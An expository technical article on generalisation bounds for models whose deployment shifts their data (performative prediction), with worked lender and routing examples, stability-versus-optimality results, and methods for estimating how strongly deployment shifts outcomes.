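# Generalisation bounds for learners whose deployed models shift the data

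## Ordinary error bounds and what changes when a model shifts its data

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that, with a stated probability, a predictive model's average error on new examples will exceed its average error on the training examples by no more than a given amount. The standard bounds in statistical learning theory assume that a single fixed distribution generates both the training examples and the cases the model is later used on.

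Deployment can break that assumption, because people and institutions act on predictions. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and the road fills. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which opened this line of work in machine learning when its first version appeared in 2020. Predictions that change what they predict are called performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologise" performs the apology rather than describing one.

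### Risk, generalisation gap and excess risk

A model has parameters θ, and a loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores its prediction on one example z. For a lender, z might consist of a borrower's features x, such as income and past payments, and an outcome y, which is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The risk of the model on a distribution Q is its expected loss there:

R(θ, Q) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z has distribution Q.

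The learner does not know Q. It has a sample z₁, …, zₙ and can compute only the average loss on that sample, the empirical risk R̂(θ). Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the θ with the lowest R̂(θ).

The generalisation gap, R(θ, Q) − R̂(θ), is the amount by which the model's risk on Q exceeds its empirical risk. The excess risk is R(θ, Q) minus the lowest risk that any model in the same class attains on Q. A model with a small gap can still be poor. A lender that always forecasts a default probability of 0.5 has a squared loss of 0.25 on every borrower, so its generalisation gap is zero. If 30% of borrowers default, the best constant forecast is 0.3, which has a risk of 0.21, so the lender's excess risk within the class of constant forecasts is 0.04.

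Definitions of excess risk vary. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with the best predictor of any kind, so its definition also includes approximation error, which is how much worse the best model in the class performs than that predictor. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) compares the model only with others in the class, as above.

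### The bound for one fixed model

Suppose the learner settles on θ before it sees the sample, every loss lies between 0 and 1, and the n examples are independent draws from Q. The n losses are then independent numbers in [0, 1] whose common expected value is R(θ, Q). Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that their average strays from that value by t or more:

P(|R̂(θ) − R(θ, Q)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

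Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for t gives the margin

t = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

For n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, ln 40 is about 3.69, and the margin is about 0.043. If a classifier errs on 12% of 1,000 test cases, we can therefore be 95% confident that its true error rate is between 7.7% and 16.3%. Halving the margin requires four times as much data.

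Independence makes the sample average settle because it lets high and low losses cancel. If the 1,000 borrowers were really 100 households of ten, and each household defaulted or repaid as a block, there would be only 100 independent terms and the margin would be 0.136. The shared distribution makes the average settle around the right risk. Without it, the average would still settle, but around the risk on the wrong distribution. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) explicitly assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, and says in a footnote that this is certainly untrue in practice.

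### The bound for a model chosen from the data

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a model that the learner chose using the sample. When there are many candidates, the one with the lowest empirical risk probably scored well partly by luck. The usual remedy is to bound the gap for every candidate at once, so the guarantee holds whichever one the learner picks. With K candidates, the probability that at least one bound fails is at most K times the single-model probability. Keeping the overall failure probability at δ therefore widens the margin to √((ln K + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)). Choosing among 1,000 models raises the margin from 0.043 to 0.073.

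Most model classes are infinite, and for them K has to give way to some measure of how flexible the class is. Rademacher complexity is one. Toss a fair coin for each example to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the model in the class whose losses line up best with the signs, and average the result over coin tosses and samples:

Radₙ = E[ sup over θ of (1/n) Σ σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; θ) ].

A single model scores zero, because its losses have no relation to the coins. A class that can match almost any pattern of noise scores high. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove the standard bound. In terms of losses in [0, 1], it holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every θ in the class:

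R(θ, Q) ≤ R̂(θ) + 2 Radₙ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

Their proof concerns Φ, the largest generalisation gap in the class, and takes three steps.

1. Swapping one example for another changes Φ by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function with this property, then keeps Φ below its expected value plus √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. This step needs independent examples.
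2. Imagine a second, "ghost" sample from Q. The risk R(θ, Q) is the expected average loss on it, so the expected value of Φ is at most the expected value of the largest difference between the two samples' average losses. This is where the proof needs the training and test distributions to match, since the ghost sample stands in for the future cases.
3. Each real example and its ghost partner are interchangeable, so exchanging them at random leaves the expectation as it was. An exchange flips the sign of one difference, which brings in the coins. Splitting the sum in two then gives 2 Radₙ. This step needs each pair to share a distribution and to be independent of the other pairs.

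If the examples are independent but come from n different distributions, the three steps still work as long as each ghost example comes from the same distribution as its partner. The result bounds the model's average risk over those n distributions. Bounding its risk after deployment requires an additional term for how far the deployment distribution is from them. Dependence between examples is a bigger problem, because McDiarmid's inequality and the random exchange both stop working and the argument needs other tools.

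The classical result itself is settled. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, verified a two-sided version in the proof assistant Lean. In their formal statement, the sample comes from the n-fold product of a single probability measure, so the data points are assumed to be independent and to share the same distribution.

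For linear predictors whose weight vector has length at most B, on feature vectors of length at most r, Bandeira and colleagues show that the complexity term is at most Br/√n. With B = r = 1, n = 1,000 and a loss that changes no faster than the prediction, the two added terms are 0.063 and 0.039, a total margin of about 0.10. For yes-or-no classifiers, complexity is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity is then at most of order √(VC/n), a textbook result that *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) relies on. Bandeira and colleagues concede that for large neural networks, the worst-case complexity of the whole class is often so high that the bound becomes vacuous.

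A uniform bound also controls excess risk. Let Δ be the largest absolute gap in the class, θ̂ the empirical risk minimiser and θ* the model with the lowest true risk. Then

R(θ̂, Q) ≤ R̂(θ̂) + Δ ≤ R̂(θ*) + Δ ≤ R(θ*, Q) + 2Δ,

so the excess risk is at most 2Δ. If the training algorithm stops short of the lowest empirical risk, the shortfall adds to the total, and Jiao and colleagues call it optimisation error.

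### A lender whose forecast changes the default rate

Consider a lender that issues one forecast θ, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a borrower in some group will default. The forecast affects the interest rate, which makes the true default probability 0.3 + 0.2θ. The lender scores its forecast by squared loss, (y − θ)², where y is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise.

Perdomo and colleagues describe such a reaction by a distribution map, D(θ), which assigns to each model the data distribution that results from deploying it. In the example, D(θ) is a coin that lands on default with probability 0.3 + 0.2θ. A model's performative risk is its risk on the distribution that its own deployment produces:

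PR(θ) = R(θ, D(θ)).

The parameters now appear twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution.

Suppose the lender has deployed θ = 0 and tests a new forecast, θ = 0.3, on its past borrowers, 30% of whom defaulted. The new forecast's risk on that distribution is 0.21. Once the lender deploys it, the default probability rises to 0.36 and the risk rises by 0.024 to 0.234. The lender could not detect this increase by collecting more data from before the deployment. With 1,000 past borrowers, the Hoeffding margin is 0.043, which happens to be wide enough to cover the increase. Beyond about 3,200 borrowers, the margin is smaller than the increase. With 100,000, the lender would have a guarantee accurate to 0.004 for the risk on past borrowers, which is 0.024 below the risk after deployment.

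If φ is the model that was in use when the lender collected its sample, the full error splits exactly:

PR(θ) − R̂(θ) = [R(θ, D(θ)) − R(θ, D(φ))] + [R(θ, D(φ)) − R̂(θ)].

The first bracket is the effect of the shift, which does not depend on sample size for fixed θ and φ. The second is the ordinary generalisation gap, which shrinks as n grows.

### Stable and optimal models

The obvious response is to retrain. In repeated risk minimisation, the learner retrains in rounds, each time choosing the model with the lowest risk on the distribution that the last deployed model produced. Repeated empirical risk minimisation is the same procedure on finite samples. Under squared loss, the best constant forecast is the default probability. A lender that starts from θ = 0 and knows each distribution exactly therefore moves to 0.3, then 0.36, then 0.372, converging to 0.375.

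| Forecast θ | Risk on the distribution behind the training data | Default probability after deployment | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2100 | 0.3600 | 0.2340 |
| 0.36 | 0.2304 | 0.3720 | 0.2338 |
| 0.372 | 0.2336 | 0.3744 | 0.2342 |
| 0.375 | 0.2344 | 0.3750 | 0.2344 |

A forecast of 0.375 equals the default probability it brings about, and retraining leaves it unchanged. Such a model is called performatively stable. It is the best fit to the distribution it produces, so its excess risk on that distribution is zero. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, and in this example it forecasts one third instead.

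Economists studied the stable forecast long before machine learning researchers did. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey with the same main title as the founding paper, traces the history back to Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so defeat itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. If the outcome is plotted against the forecast, with both between 0 and 1, an unbroken curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. The lender's line starts at 0.3, above the diagonal, ends at 0.5, below it, and crosses at 0.375.

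Perdomo and colleagues replaced the single published number with a parameterised model, and the single result with a distribution of features and outcomes. Continuity of a curve is then no longer enough, and the theory must include a measure of how far a distribution moves.

### Wasserstein distance, sensitivity and the shape of the loss

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one into the other. When the default probability rises from 0.30 to 0.36, a mass of 0.06 has to move from "repay" (0) to "default" (1), a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.06. This distance is useful for risk bounds because, if the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the data, a model's risks on two distributions differ by at most L times the distance between them. For the forecast 0.3, the loss is 0.09 on a borrower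 who repays and 0.49 on one who defaults. The difference, 0.40, times 0.06 gives the 0.024 by which the lender's risk rose.

The sensitivity ε is the largest such shift per unit change in the model's parameters. Formally, the distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖.

The lender's sensitivity ε is 0.2. If ε were 0, the distribution would be fixed, as in the ordinary setting. The value of ε depends on units, so if the lender wrote its forecasts as percentages from 0 to 100, ε would be 0.002 for the same borrowers.

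Two more constants describe the loss. The loss is γ-strongly convex if, as a function of θ, it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as a parabola with second derivative γ. A larger γ means that the loss is guaranteed to rise faster as θ moves away from its best value. The loss is β-smooth if its gradient in θ changes by at most β per unit change in θ or in the data. The gradient of the lender's squared loss is 2(θ − y), so both constants equal 2. Each round multiplies the lender's distance from 0.375 by εβ/γ, which is 0.2 here. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when εβ/γ is below 1.

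### Which changes the learner causes

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model, which is called exogenous drift. For example, a recession might raise the lender's base default rate from 0.3 to 0.36 regardless of the lender's forecast. Endogenous drift is the part that the learner's own models or actions cause, and here the term 0.2θ produces it. If a lender changed its forecast from 0 to 0.3 and then saw defaults climb from 30% to 36%, it could not tell from those figures alone which kind of drift had occurred.

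The effect of drift on a bound depends on what drives the drift. If the path of distributions is exogenous and fixed in advance, the examples can still be independent, and the bound then loosens only by the distance between past and future distributions. Endogenous drift makes the next distribution depend on the current model, and so on the sample that produced it. From the second round on, the examples depend on earlier ones, and both assumptions of the classical proof can fail together.

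The basic distribution map omits exogenous drift. It is also stateless, meaning that the same model always produces the same distribution, regardless of when it is deployed or what came before. Rodemann and colleagues use a more general version in which the next distribution depends on both the current one and the model. They use the terms differently, calling a reaction endogenous when it comes from people's strategic behaviour and exogenous when it comes from a treatment, such as a place on a job-training course. Both count as endogenous drift in the sense above, because the learner's predictions trigger both.

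### Reaction in the features and reaction in the outcomes

Kehrenberg and colleagues separate two ways a bank's model can change the data. The outcome y changes if a high predicted risk leads to a high interest rate and that rate leads to default. The features x change when customers rearrange their payments because they know what lowers their predicted risk. The running example has no features, so only the outcome reacts.

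Strategic classification studies people who adjust to a decision rule, mainly by changing their features. In the version that Perdomo and colleagues use, each person changes x to get the best result, net of the effort or expense of the change, and keeps the same y. The relation between features and outcomes still shifts. Suppose 100 borrowers have a clean payment record and 10% of them will default, while another 100 lack one and 40% of them will default. If a random half of the second group clean up their records but change nothing else, the clean-record group grows to 150 people and its default rate doubles to 20%, while the overall rate stays at 25%.

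Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank might deal with the interest-rate effect by predicting default conditional on the rate, but they regard strategic changes in the features as harder to fix. Altered features are visible sooner, in the next batch of applications, whereas a change in default rates shows only as borrowers repay or default.

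## Choosing the error to bound

When the data come from one fixed distribution, a model's error on new data has a single meaning. When people react to a deployed model, the distribution changes, so a bound has to specify which distribution its risk refers to. A bound on excess risk also has to specify what data the comparison model would have been evaluated on. Depending on these choices, the same model can rank best or worst among those available.

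### Whether the sample, the population or both react

Rodemann and colleagues classify the cases by who reacts to the predictions. In one of their examples, a company tests a new routing model on users in San Francisco (the sample) before releasing it to the whole Bay Area (the population). Drivers avoid roads where the app predicts a jam, so the test changes the trips on which the company retrains.

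| Who reacts | Routing app | Error to bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The company keeps its predictions private | Ordinary excess risk |
| Sample only | Only the test users see predictions | Excess risk on the original population |
| Population only | The company trains on trips that predate the model, then releases it | Excess risk on the shifted population |
| Both | The company tests, retrains on the test users, then releases | Excess risk on the shifted population, or its sum over rounds if retraining continues |

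Let P₀ be the population's distribution before anyone reacts, and θ̂ the model that the company ends up with after the test. The excess risk on the original population is

R(θ̂, P₀) − min over θ of R(θ, P₀).

This is the ordinary excess risk, except that the retraining data no longer come from P₀. It suits a model whose predictions the wider population will never see, such as one that the company uses only for its own planning. If the company intends to release the model, this is the wrong quantity, because drivers across the Bay Area will then react too. With P₁ for the distribution after the population has reacted to θ̂, the excess risk on the shifted population is

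R(θ̂, P₁) − min over θ of R(θ, P₁).

The formula is the same whether or not the sample reacted first, but the bounds differ because a sample that has reacted represents P₀ less reliably. In the bounds that Rodemann and colleagues prove, the penalty grows with the response rate m/n, the share of sampled units whose data change.

The routing example fits the theory imperfectly, because the bounds assume that the first sample is drawn independently from the population, and drivers from a single city are not drawn that way. Test users picked at random across the Bay Area would fit better. Even then, test drivers who leave a road make it faster for everyone else, so it is an idealisation to assume that only the sample reacts.

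### What data the comparison model faces

In the second formula, the comparison model has to predict P₁, the data that θ̂ produced. Had the company released the comparison model instead, drivers would have reacted to that one. The excess risk over the performative optimum takes this into account by giving each model the data that it would itself produce:

PR(θ̂) − PR(θ_PO), where θ_PO is a performatively optimal model.

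This is the natural error to bound for someone who must choose one model to keep in use and cares about the loss it will incur.

The excess risk on the shifted population measures how close a model is to being stable. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call a model approximately stable if its excess risk on its own induced distribution is below a stated tolerance. Even a model with no excess risk on that distribution can have a high performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected after deployment never contradict them.

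Stability is also easier to check than optimality. A lender can test for stability by collecting data under its current forecast, fitting a new forecast to those data and seeing whether the new one does better. No such test exists for optimality, because data gathered under one model do not generally show how people would respond to another.

### The lender under three targets

Replace the lender's base default rate of 0.3 with a general base rate b, so that the default probability is p = b + 0.2θ. The performative risk under squared loss splits into two parts:

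PR(θ) = p(1 − p) + (p − θ)².

The first part is the unpredictability of the outcome, which is largest at p = 0.5. The second is the squared distance between the forecast and the default rate it causes. Substituting for p in their sum gives b + (0.2 − 2b)θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = (b − 0.1)/0.6. The stable forecast, which equals the default rate it causes, is b/0.8. The first fit, made on data from before the reaction, is b.

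| Base rate | Forecast | Default rate after deployment | Excess risk, original population | Excess risk, shifted population | Excess risk over the optimum | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | First fit, 0.300 | 0.360 | 0 | 0.0036 | 0.0007 | 0.2340 |
| 0.3 | Optimal, 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0 | 0.2333 |
| 0.3 | Stable, 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.0056 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.2344 |
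| 0.6 | First fit, 0.600 | 0.720 | 0 | 0.0144 | 0.0327 | 0.2160 |
| 0.6 | Stable, 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0042 | 0.1875 |
| 0.6 | Optimal, 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.0544 | 0.0044 | 0 | 0.1833 |

At either base rate, each of the three forecasts is best under one target. With a base rate of 0.3, retraining moves the lender's forecast past the optimum, and the stable forecast has a slightly higher performative risk than the first fit. With a base rate of 0.6, retraining moves the forecast most of the way to the optimum and reduces performative risk from 0.2160 to 0.1875. At this sensitivity, the stable forecast beats the first fit when the base rate is above 4/13 (about 0.31).

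At a base rate of 0.6, the optimal forecast deliberately overstates the default rate by 6.7 percentage points, which pushes the rate up to 76.7%, compared with 75% under the stable forecast. The lender gains because defaults become easier to predict as they approach certainty. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, which means fitting the current data. A low performative risk is therefore good for whoever bears the loss but may be bad for the borrowers.

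At a base rate of 0.4, the stable and optimal forecasts are both 0.5. The default rate is then also 0.5, where p(1 − p) is flat, so the lender gains nothing by shifting the default rate slightly in either direction.

### How far apart stable and optimal models can be

Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between the two kinds of model:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ,

where θ_PS is a stable model. The result has three assumptions. The loss is γ-strongly convex in the parameters, it changes by at most L_z per unit change in the data, and the distribution map is ε-sensitive. If there are several stable or optimal models, the bound covers every pair. It does not require retraining to converge.

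The proof compares both models on the distribution that the stable one produces. Let d be the distance between them.

1. The stable model has the lowest risk on D(θ_PS). Strong convexity makes any other model worse there by at least γ/2 times the squared distance, so R(θ_PO, D(θ_PS)) ≥ PR(θ_PS) + (γ/2)d².
2. The distributions D(θ_PS) and D(θ_PO) are at most εd apart in Wasserstein distance, so R(θ_PO, D(θ_PS)) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + L_zεd.
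3. By definition, PR(θ_PO) ≤ PR(θ_PS). Combining the three inequalities gives (γ/2)d² ≤ L_zεd, and dividing by d gives the bound.

For the lender, γ is 2 and ε is 0.2. The loss on a defaulter and the loss on a repayer differ by |1 − 2θ|, which is at most 1, so L_z is 1 and the bound on the distance is 0.2. The true distance is 0.042 when the base rate is 0.3 and 0.083 when it is 0.6.

What the lender wants to know is the difference in risk. Perdomo and colleagues derive a limit of 2L_zε(L_θ + L_zε)/γ, where L_θ is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the parameters. With L_θ = 2, this comes to 0.44, which is useless, since the performative risks of all forecasts between 0 and 1 span only 0.27 at the lower base rate and 0.42 at the higher one. Steps 1 and 2 of the proof already give a better limit. Together they imply

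PR(θ_PS) − PR(θ_PO) ≤ L_zεd − (γ/2)d² ≤ (L_zε)²/(2γ),

because the middle expression is largest at d = L_zε/γ. For the lender, the limit is 0.01, and the true differences are 0.001 and 0.004.

These limits are informative only when L_zε is small relative to γ. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model is the worst one in the class. In a one-dimensional version, θ lies between −1 and 1, the data point z always equals 0.8θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Substituting for z gives a performative risk of −0.3θ². (Adding a constant to the loss would make the risk nonnegative without affecting the example.) The optimal models are θ = 1 and θ = −1, with a risk of −0.3. A learner that starts at θ = 1 and retrains repeatedly moves to 0.8, then 0.64, and on towards 0. Its performative risk rises every round towards 0, the highest value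 in the class.

This learner has improved when judged on the shifted population. However, the model θ = 0 has no excess risk on the data it produces, while θ = 1 has an excess risk of 0.02 on the data it produces. A bound on excess risk would therefore favour θ = 0, the worse model.

The loss in this example is well behaved, with β = γ = 1, and ε = 0.8, so retraining meets the convergence condition ε < γ/β. Miller and colleagues show that the reversal occurs in their example whenever ε > γ/(2β). When ε is between that value and γ/β, the theory guarantees that retraining converges, and in this example it converges to the worst model. The distance bound is 1.6 here, although no model in the class is more than 1 away from θ = 0. The bound on the difference in risk is 0.32 and the true difference is 0.30, so no argument from the same three constants could improve on it by much. Widening the range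 of θ to [−r, r] multiplies the true difference by r², so it can be arbitrarily large.

Larger samples do not close the gap between a stable and an optimal model. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) studies retraining that guards against errors in the estimated distribution, and describes the distance between its own stable and optimal models as irreducible and independent of the algorithm. This limit applies to any method that converges to the stable model, but not to methods that search for the optimum directly.

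Researchers do not yet have general conditions under which stable and optimal models coincide. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) asks what structure in the distribution map would make stable models optimal, and Farina and Perdomo still listed the question as open in September 2026. The lender's two models coincide only because the base rate is exactly 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar coin-toss example, except that a feature makes one side more likely from the start, and there the two models coincide only if ε is zero.

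### Errors that build up over rounds

A company that keeps retraining after release may care about its total error. Rodemann and colleagues define the cumulative excess risk as

Σ over t of [R(θ_t, P_t) − min over θ of R(θ, P_t)],

where P_t is the population's distribution after it has reacted to θ_t. The target is relevant only to an institution that has data on its whole population, such as a routing company that logs every user's trips. As in the single-round version, the comparison model in each round takes the distribution as given.

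Performative regret, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use for learners that explore different models, adds up PR(θ_t) − PR(θ_PO) instead. The two sums can behave quite differently. Suppose the lender with a base rate of 0.3 starts at the first fit and keeps retraining indefinitely. Its excess risk on the shifted population is 0.0036 in the first round and falls by a factor of 25 in each later one, so the cumulative excess risk never exceeds 0.004. Its performative regret grows by about 0.001 per round and reaches roughly 1.04 after 1,000 rounds. A bound showing that the average excess risk per round tends to zero would be correct for this lender, but it would not measure how far the lender's performative risk stays above the optimum.

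Rodemann and colleagues measure sampling error with an inferential gap, which sums R(θ̂_t, P_t) − R(θ_t, P_t) over the rounds. θ̂_t comes from retraining on samples, and θ_t from a hypothetical parallel process that retrains on the whole population. The gap is the right quantity for an analyst who accepts retraining as a procedure and wants to know how much working from a sample adds to the risk. Existing theory shows that the gap vanishes in the stateless case as the sample grows, but Rodemann and colleagues leave a finite-sample bound to future work.

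All of these targets depend on when the reaction happens. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may settle within hours of a change in recommended routes, whereas loan applicants may take years to learn how a new model works. For slow reactions, they describe the long-term performative risk, a model's risk on the distribution that the population eventually reaches if the model stays in place. Suppose only half of the borrowers' reaction appears in the first year. With a forecast of 0.3, the default rate that year is 0.33 and the risk is 0.222, while the long-term risk is 0.234.

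An operator who updates a model frequently may be less interested in the long term than in whether the losses on its dashboard are a good guide to the next round. Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, takes the example of a recommender system that learns from users' responses while its recommendations change their preferences. Let Q_t be the distribution of users' behaviour in round t, when the operator records the losses of model θ_t, and Q_{t+1} the distribution in the next round. The one-step-ahead risk is

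R⁺ = (1/T) Σ over t of R(θ_t, Q_{t+1}).

This target measures how well the operator can forecast its own losses. It doesn't compare the deployed model with any other, so a consistently poor model can score perfectly. It also covers exogenous drift, because Q_{t+1} may differ from Q_t for any reason.

If L̂ is the average recorded loss, adding and subtracting the risk on the current distributions gives

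|L̂ − R⁺| ≤ |L̂ − (1/T) Σ R(θ_t, Q_t)| + (1/T) Σ |R(θ_t, Q_{t+1}) − R(θ_t, Q_t)|.

The first term is sampling error and the second is drift. At a base rate of 0.3, the lender's first three forecasts are 0.3, 0.36 and 0.372. Ignoring sampling error, their average risk is 0.2247 on the distributions to which the lender fitted them and 0.2340 on the distributions that followed. Most of the 0.0093 gap comes from the first round.

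Here every shift raised the lender's risk. If the risk instead rises by 0.05 after one round and falls by 0.05 after the next, the two changes cancel in the averages and the left-hand side can be zero, while the drift term is 0.05. Zaichyk warns that an average loss curve can therefore be misleading when a system learns from data it also influences.

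## Measuring how strongly deployment shifts the data

The examples so far assumed that the lender's sensitivity was 0.2. In practice someone has to estimate it, and a bound that relies on too low an estimate may not hold.

### What one deployment leaves open

Suppose the lender has only ever issued the forecast 0.3, and 36% of its borrowers defaulted. That rate could result from a base rate of 0.3 with a sensitivity of 0.2, a base rate of 0.36 with no reaction to the forecast, or a base rate of 0.21 with a sensitivity of 0.5. If the lender raised its forecast to 0.6, these explanations would predict default rates of 42%, 36% and 51%, respectively. More data under the old forecast would make the estimate of the 36% rate more precise, but would not help the lender choose between the three explanations.

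A model that uses features gives different borrowers different forecasts, but these differences usually don't supply the missing variation, as Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) explain in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. They study the case where each person's prediction can change their own outcome but not their features. If the deployed model is a fixed function of the features, two borrowers with the same features always get the same forecast. Borrowers with high forecasts may default more often because of the forecast, or because of the features that led to it. Without further assumptions, even an unlimited sample cannot separate the two effects.

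They demonstrated the problem with simulated outcomes based on census income data. Each outcome was a linear function of the features plus α times the prediction, and the deployed model's predictions almost exactly matched the linear function of the features. They then fitted a regression to 200,000 examples, using the features and the recorded predictions as inputs. It gave the prediction a coefficient of 1 + α instead of the true α, and gave the features no weight. Under a different deployed model, this regression did worse than one that left the predictions out.

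Leaving out the old model's predictions causes an error that grows with how strongly people react to them and how much the new model's predictions differ from them. An analyst therefore needs a record of what the old model predicted for each person, but Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang note that few benchmark datasets contain one.

### Where usable variation comes from

The lender can solve this problem by adding random noise to each forecast before acting on it. Borrowers with identical features then get different forecasts, and any systematic difference in their default rates is due to the forecasts. This identifies the reaction to every forecast that the noise could have produced for a given borrower. If the noise is at most 0.05 in either direction, the lender learns nothing about the reaction to a forecast 0.3 away from the original, unless it assumes a shape for the reaction.

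Random forecasts may be unacceptable, however. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang point out that regulation stops lenders from assigning interest rates at random, and they identify two other sources of variation. The first is a cutoff, such as a predicted risk above which a bank charges a higher rate. Applicants just above and just below it are nearly alike, so a jump in defaults there measures the effect of the higher rate. This estimate applies only near the cutoff unless the rate affects everyone equally. The second is a deployed model more complex than the direct link between features and outcomes. If default depends linearly on income apart from the effect of the predictions, and the model includes income squared, any curvature in the default rate must come from the predictions. That inference fails if the direct link is itself curved.

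In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) reach a similar conclusion about switching a system on or replacing it with a retrained version. Without randomised deployment, data from one regime do not identify outcomes under the other. An analyst can overcome this by measuring, in both regimes, additional variables that account for the system's whole effect on the outcome. For a bank, the interest rate might be such a variable if the forecast affects default only through it.

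Comparing successive deployments is simpler but riskier. Suppose the lender forecasts 0.2 one year and 0.3 the next, and a recession adds two percentage points to defaults in the second year. The default rate rises from 34% to 38%, so the estimated sensitivity is 0.4, twice the true value. Randomly assigning borrowers to the two forecasts in the same year removes this error because the recession affects both groups.

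Randomly assigning individuals can give misleading estimates when people affect one another. For example, a side street stays clear if a routing app sends a random 1% of drivers down it, but fills up if the app sends everyone. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang exclude such spillovers from their causal model and warn that, when they occur, changing one person's prediction may have a different effect from deploying a new model. Randomising whole cities would capture more of the interaction, but each city would count as roughly one observation.

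### An experiment on search results

The best-documented field measurement comes from online search. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a Chrome extension that rearranged Google and Bing results before users saw them, so they did not need access to the search engines themselves. They wanted to measure performative power, the largest average change in users' outcomes that a platform could cause by choosing among a given set of actions. The question of how much a search engine can influence users had arisen in the European Commission's case against Google for favouring its own shopping service.

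For each search, the extension took about 40 milliseconds to hide the page, pick an arrangement at random and display the results. The control arrangement left the page unchanged. Others swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements and shopping boxes, or did both. If a user repeated a search, the extension kept the same arrangement. The researchers discarded each participant's first four days of clicks, in case knowing about the study changed their behaviour.

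Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants produced 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after preprocessing. Almost 99% of the clicks were on Google. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut the share by 27 percentage points. In the roughly 3% of searches where Google showed a shopping box, advertisements, boxes and a one-place demotion together reduced the top result's clicks by 66%.

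These figures are lower bounds on performative power, because Google could have chosen more drastic arrangements. The researchers kept the changes mild partly because their design assumes that one altered page does not affect how a user responds to the next. A Bing experiment in the Commission's investigation had ended after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse. The researchers' own participants were personal contacts rather than a random sample of users, but the Commission had reported a similar effect in the UK for a two-place demotion.

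Expressing the result as a sensitivity requires choosing units. If clicking one result instead of another counts as a distance of 1, the one-place demotion moved the click distribution by at least 0.19 in Wasserstein distance. Rankings have no natural distance between them, but if one swap counts as one unit, the sensitivity ε is at least 0.19.

Whichever result the extension placed first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt conclude that all the rankings they tried were close to performatively stable. A search engine that reordered these results by their clicks would therefore tend to keep whichever order it started with.

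### What a precise estimate costs

Suppose the lender randomly gives 1,000 borrowers a forecast of 0.2 and another 1,000 a forecast of 0.3. If 34% and 36% of them default, the estimated sensitivity is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. Its standard error is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) / |θ₂ − θ₁|,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two default rates. This comes to 0.0213/0.1, or about 0.21, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.22 to 0.62. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes about 114,000 outcomes per forecast.

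Spreading the forecasts further apart is far more efficient. The last column below shows the total squared loss above that of the optimal forecast, summed over all borrowers in the experiment.

| Forecasts compared | Standard error with 1,000 outcomes each | Outcomes per forecast for a standard error of 0.02 | Total excess loss of that larger experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.213 | 114,000 | 1,290 |
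| 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.071 | 12,600 | 445 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.021 | 1,150 | 383 |

The widest comparison costs the lender least, but it treats half of the borrowers as certain to default. Half of that group then defaults, about 150 more people than under the optimal forecast.

Comparing widely spaced forecasts also gives only the average slope between them, while ε is the steepest slope anywhere. If the default probability were 0.3 + 0.2θ² instead of 0.3 + 0.2θ, forecasts of 0 and 1 would still produce default rates of 30% and 50%, but ε would rise from 0.2 to 0.4.

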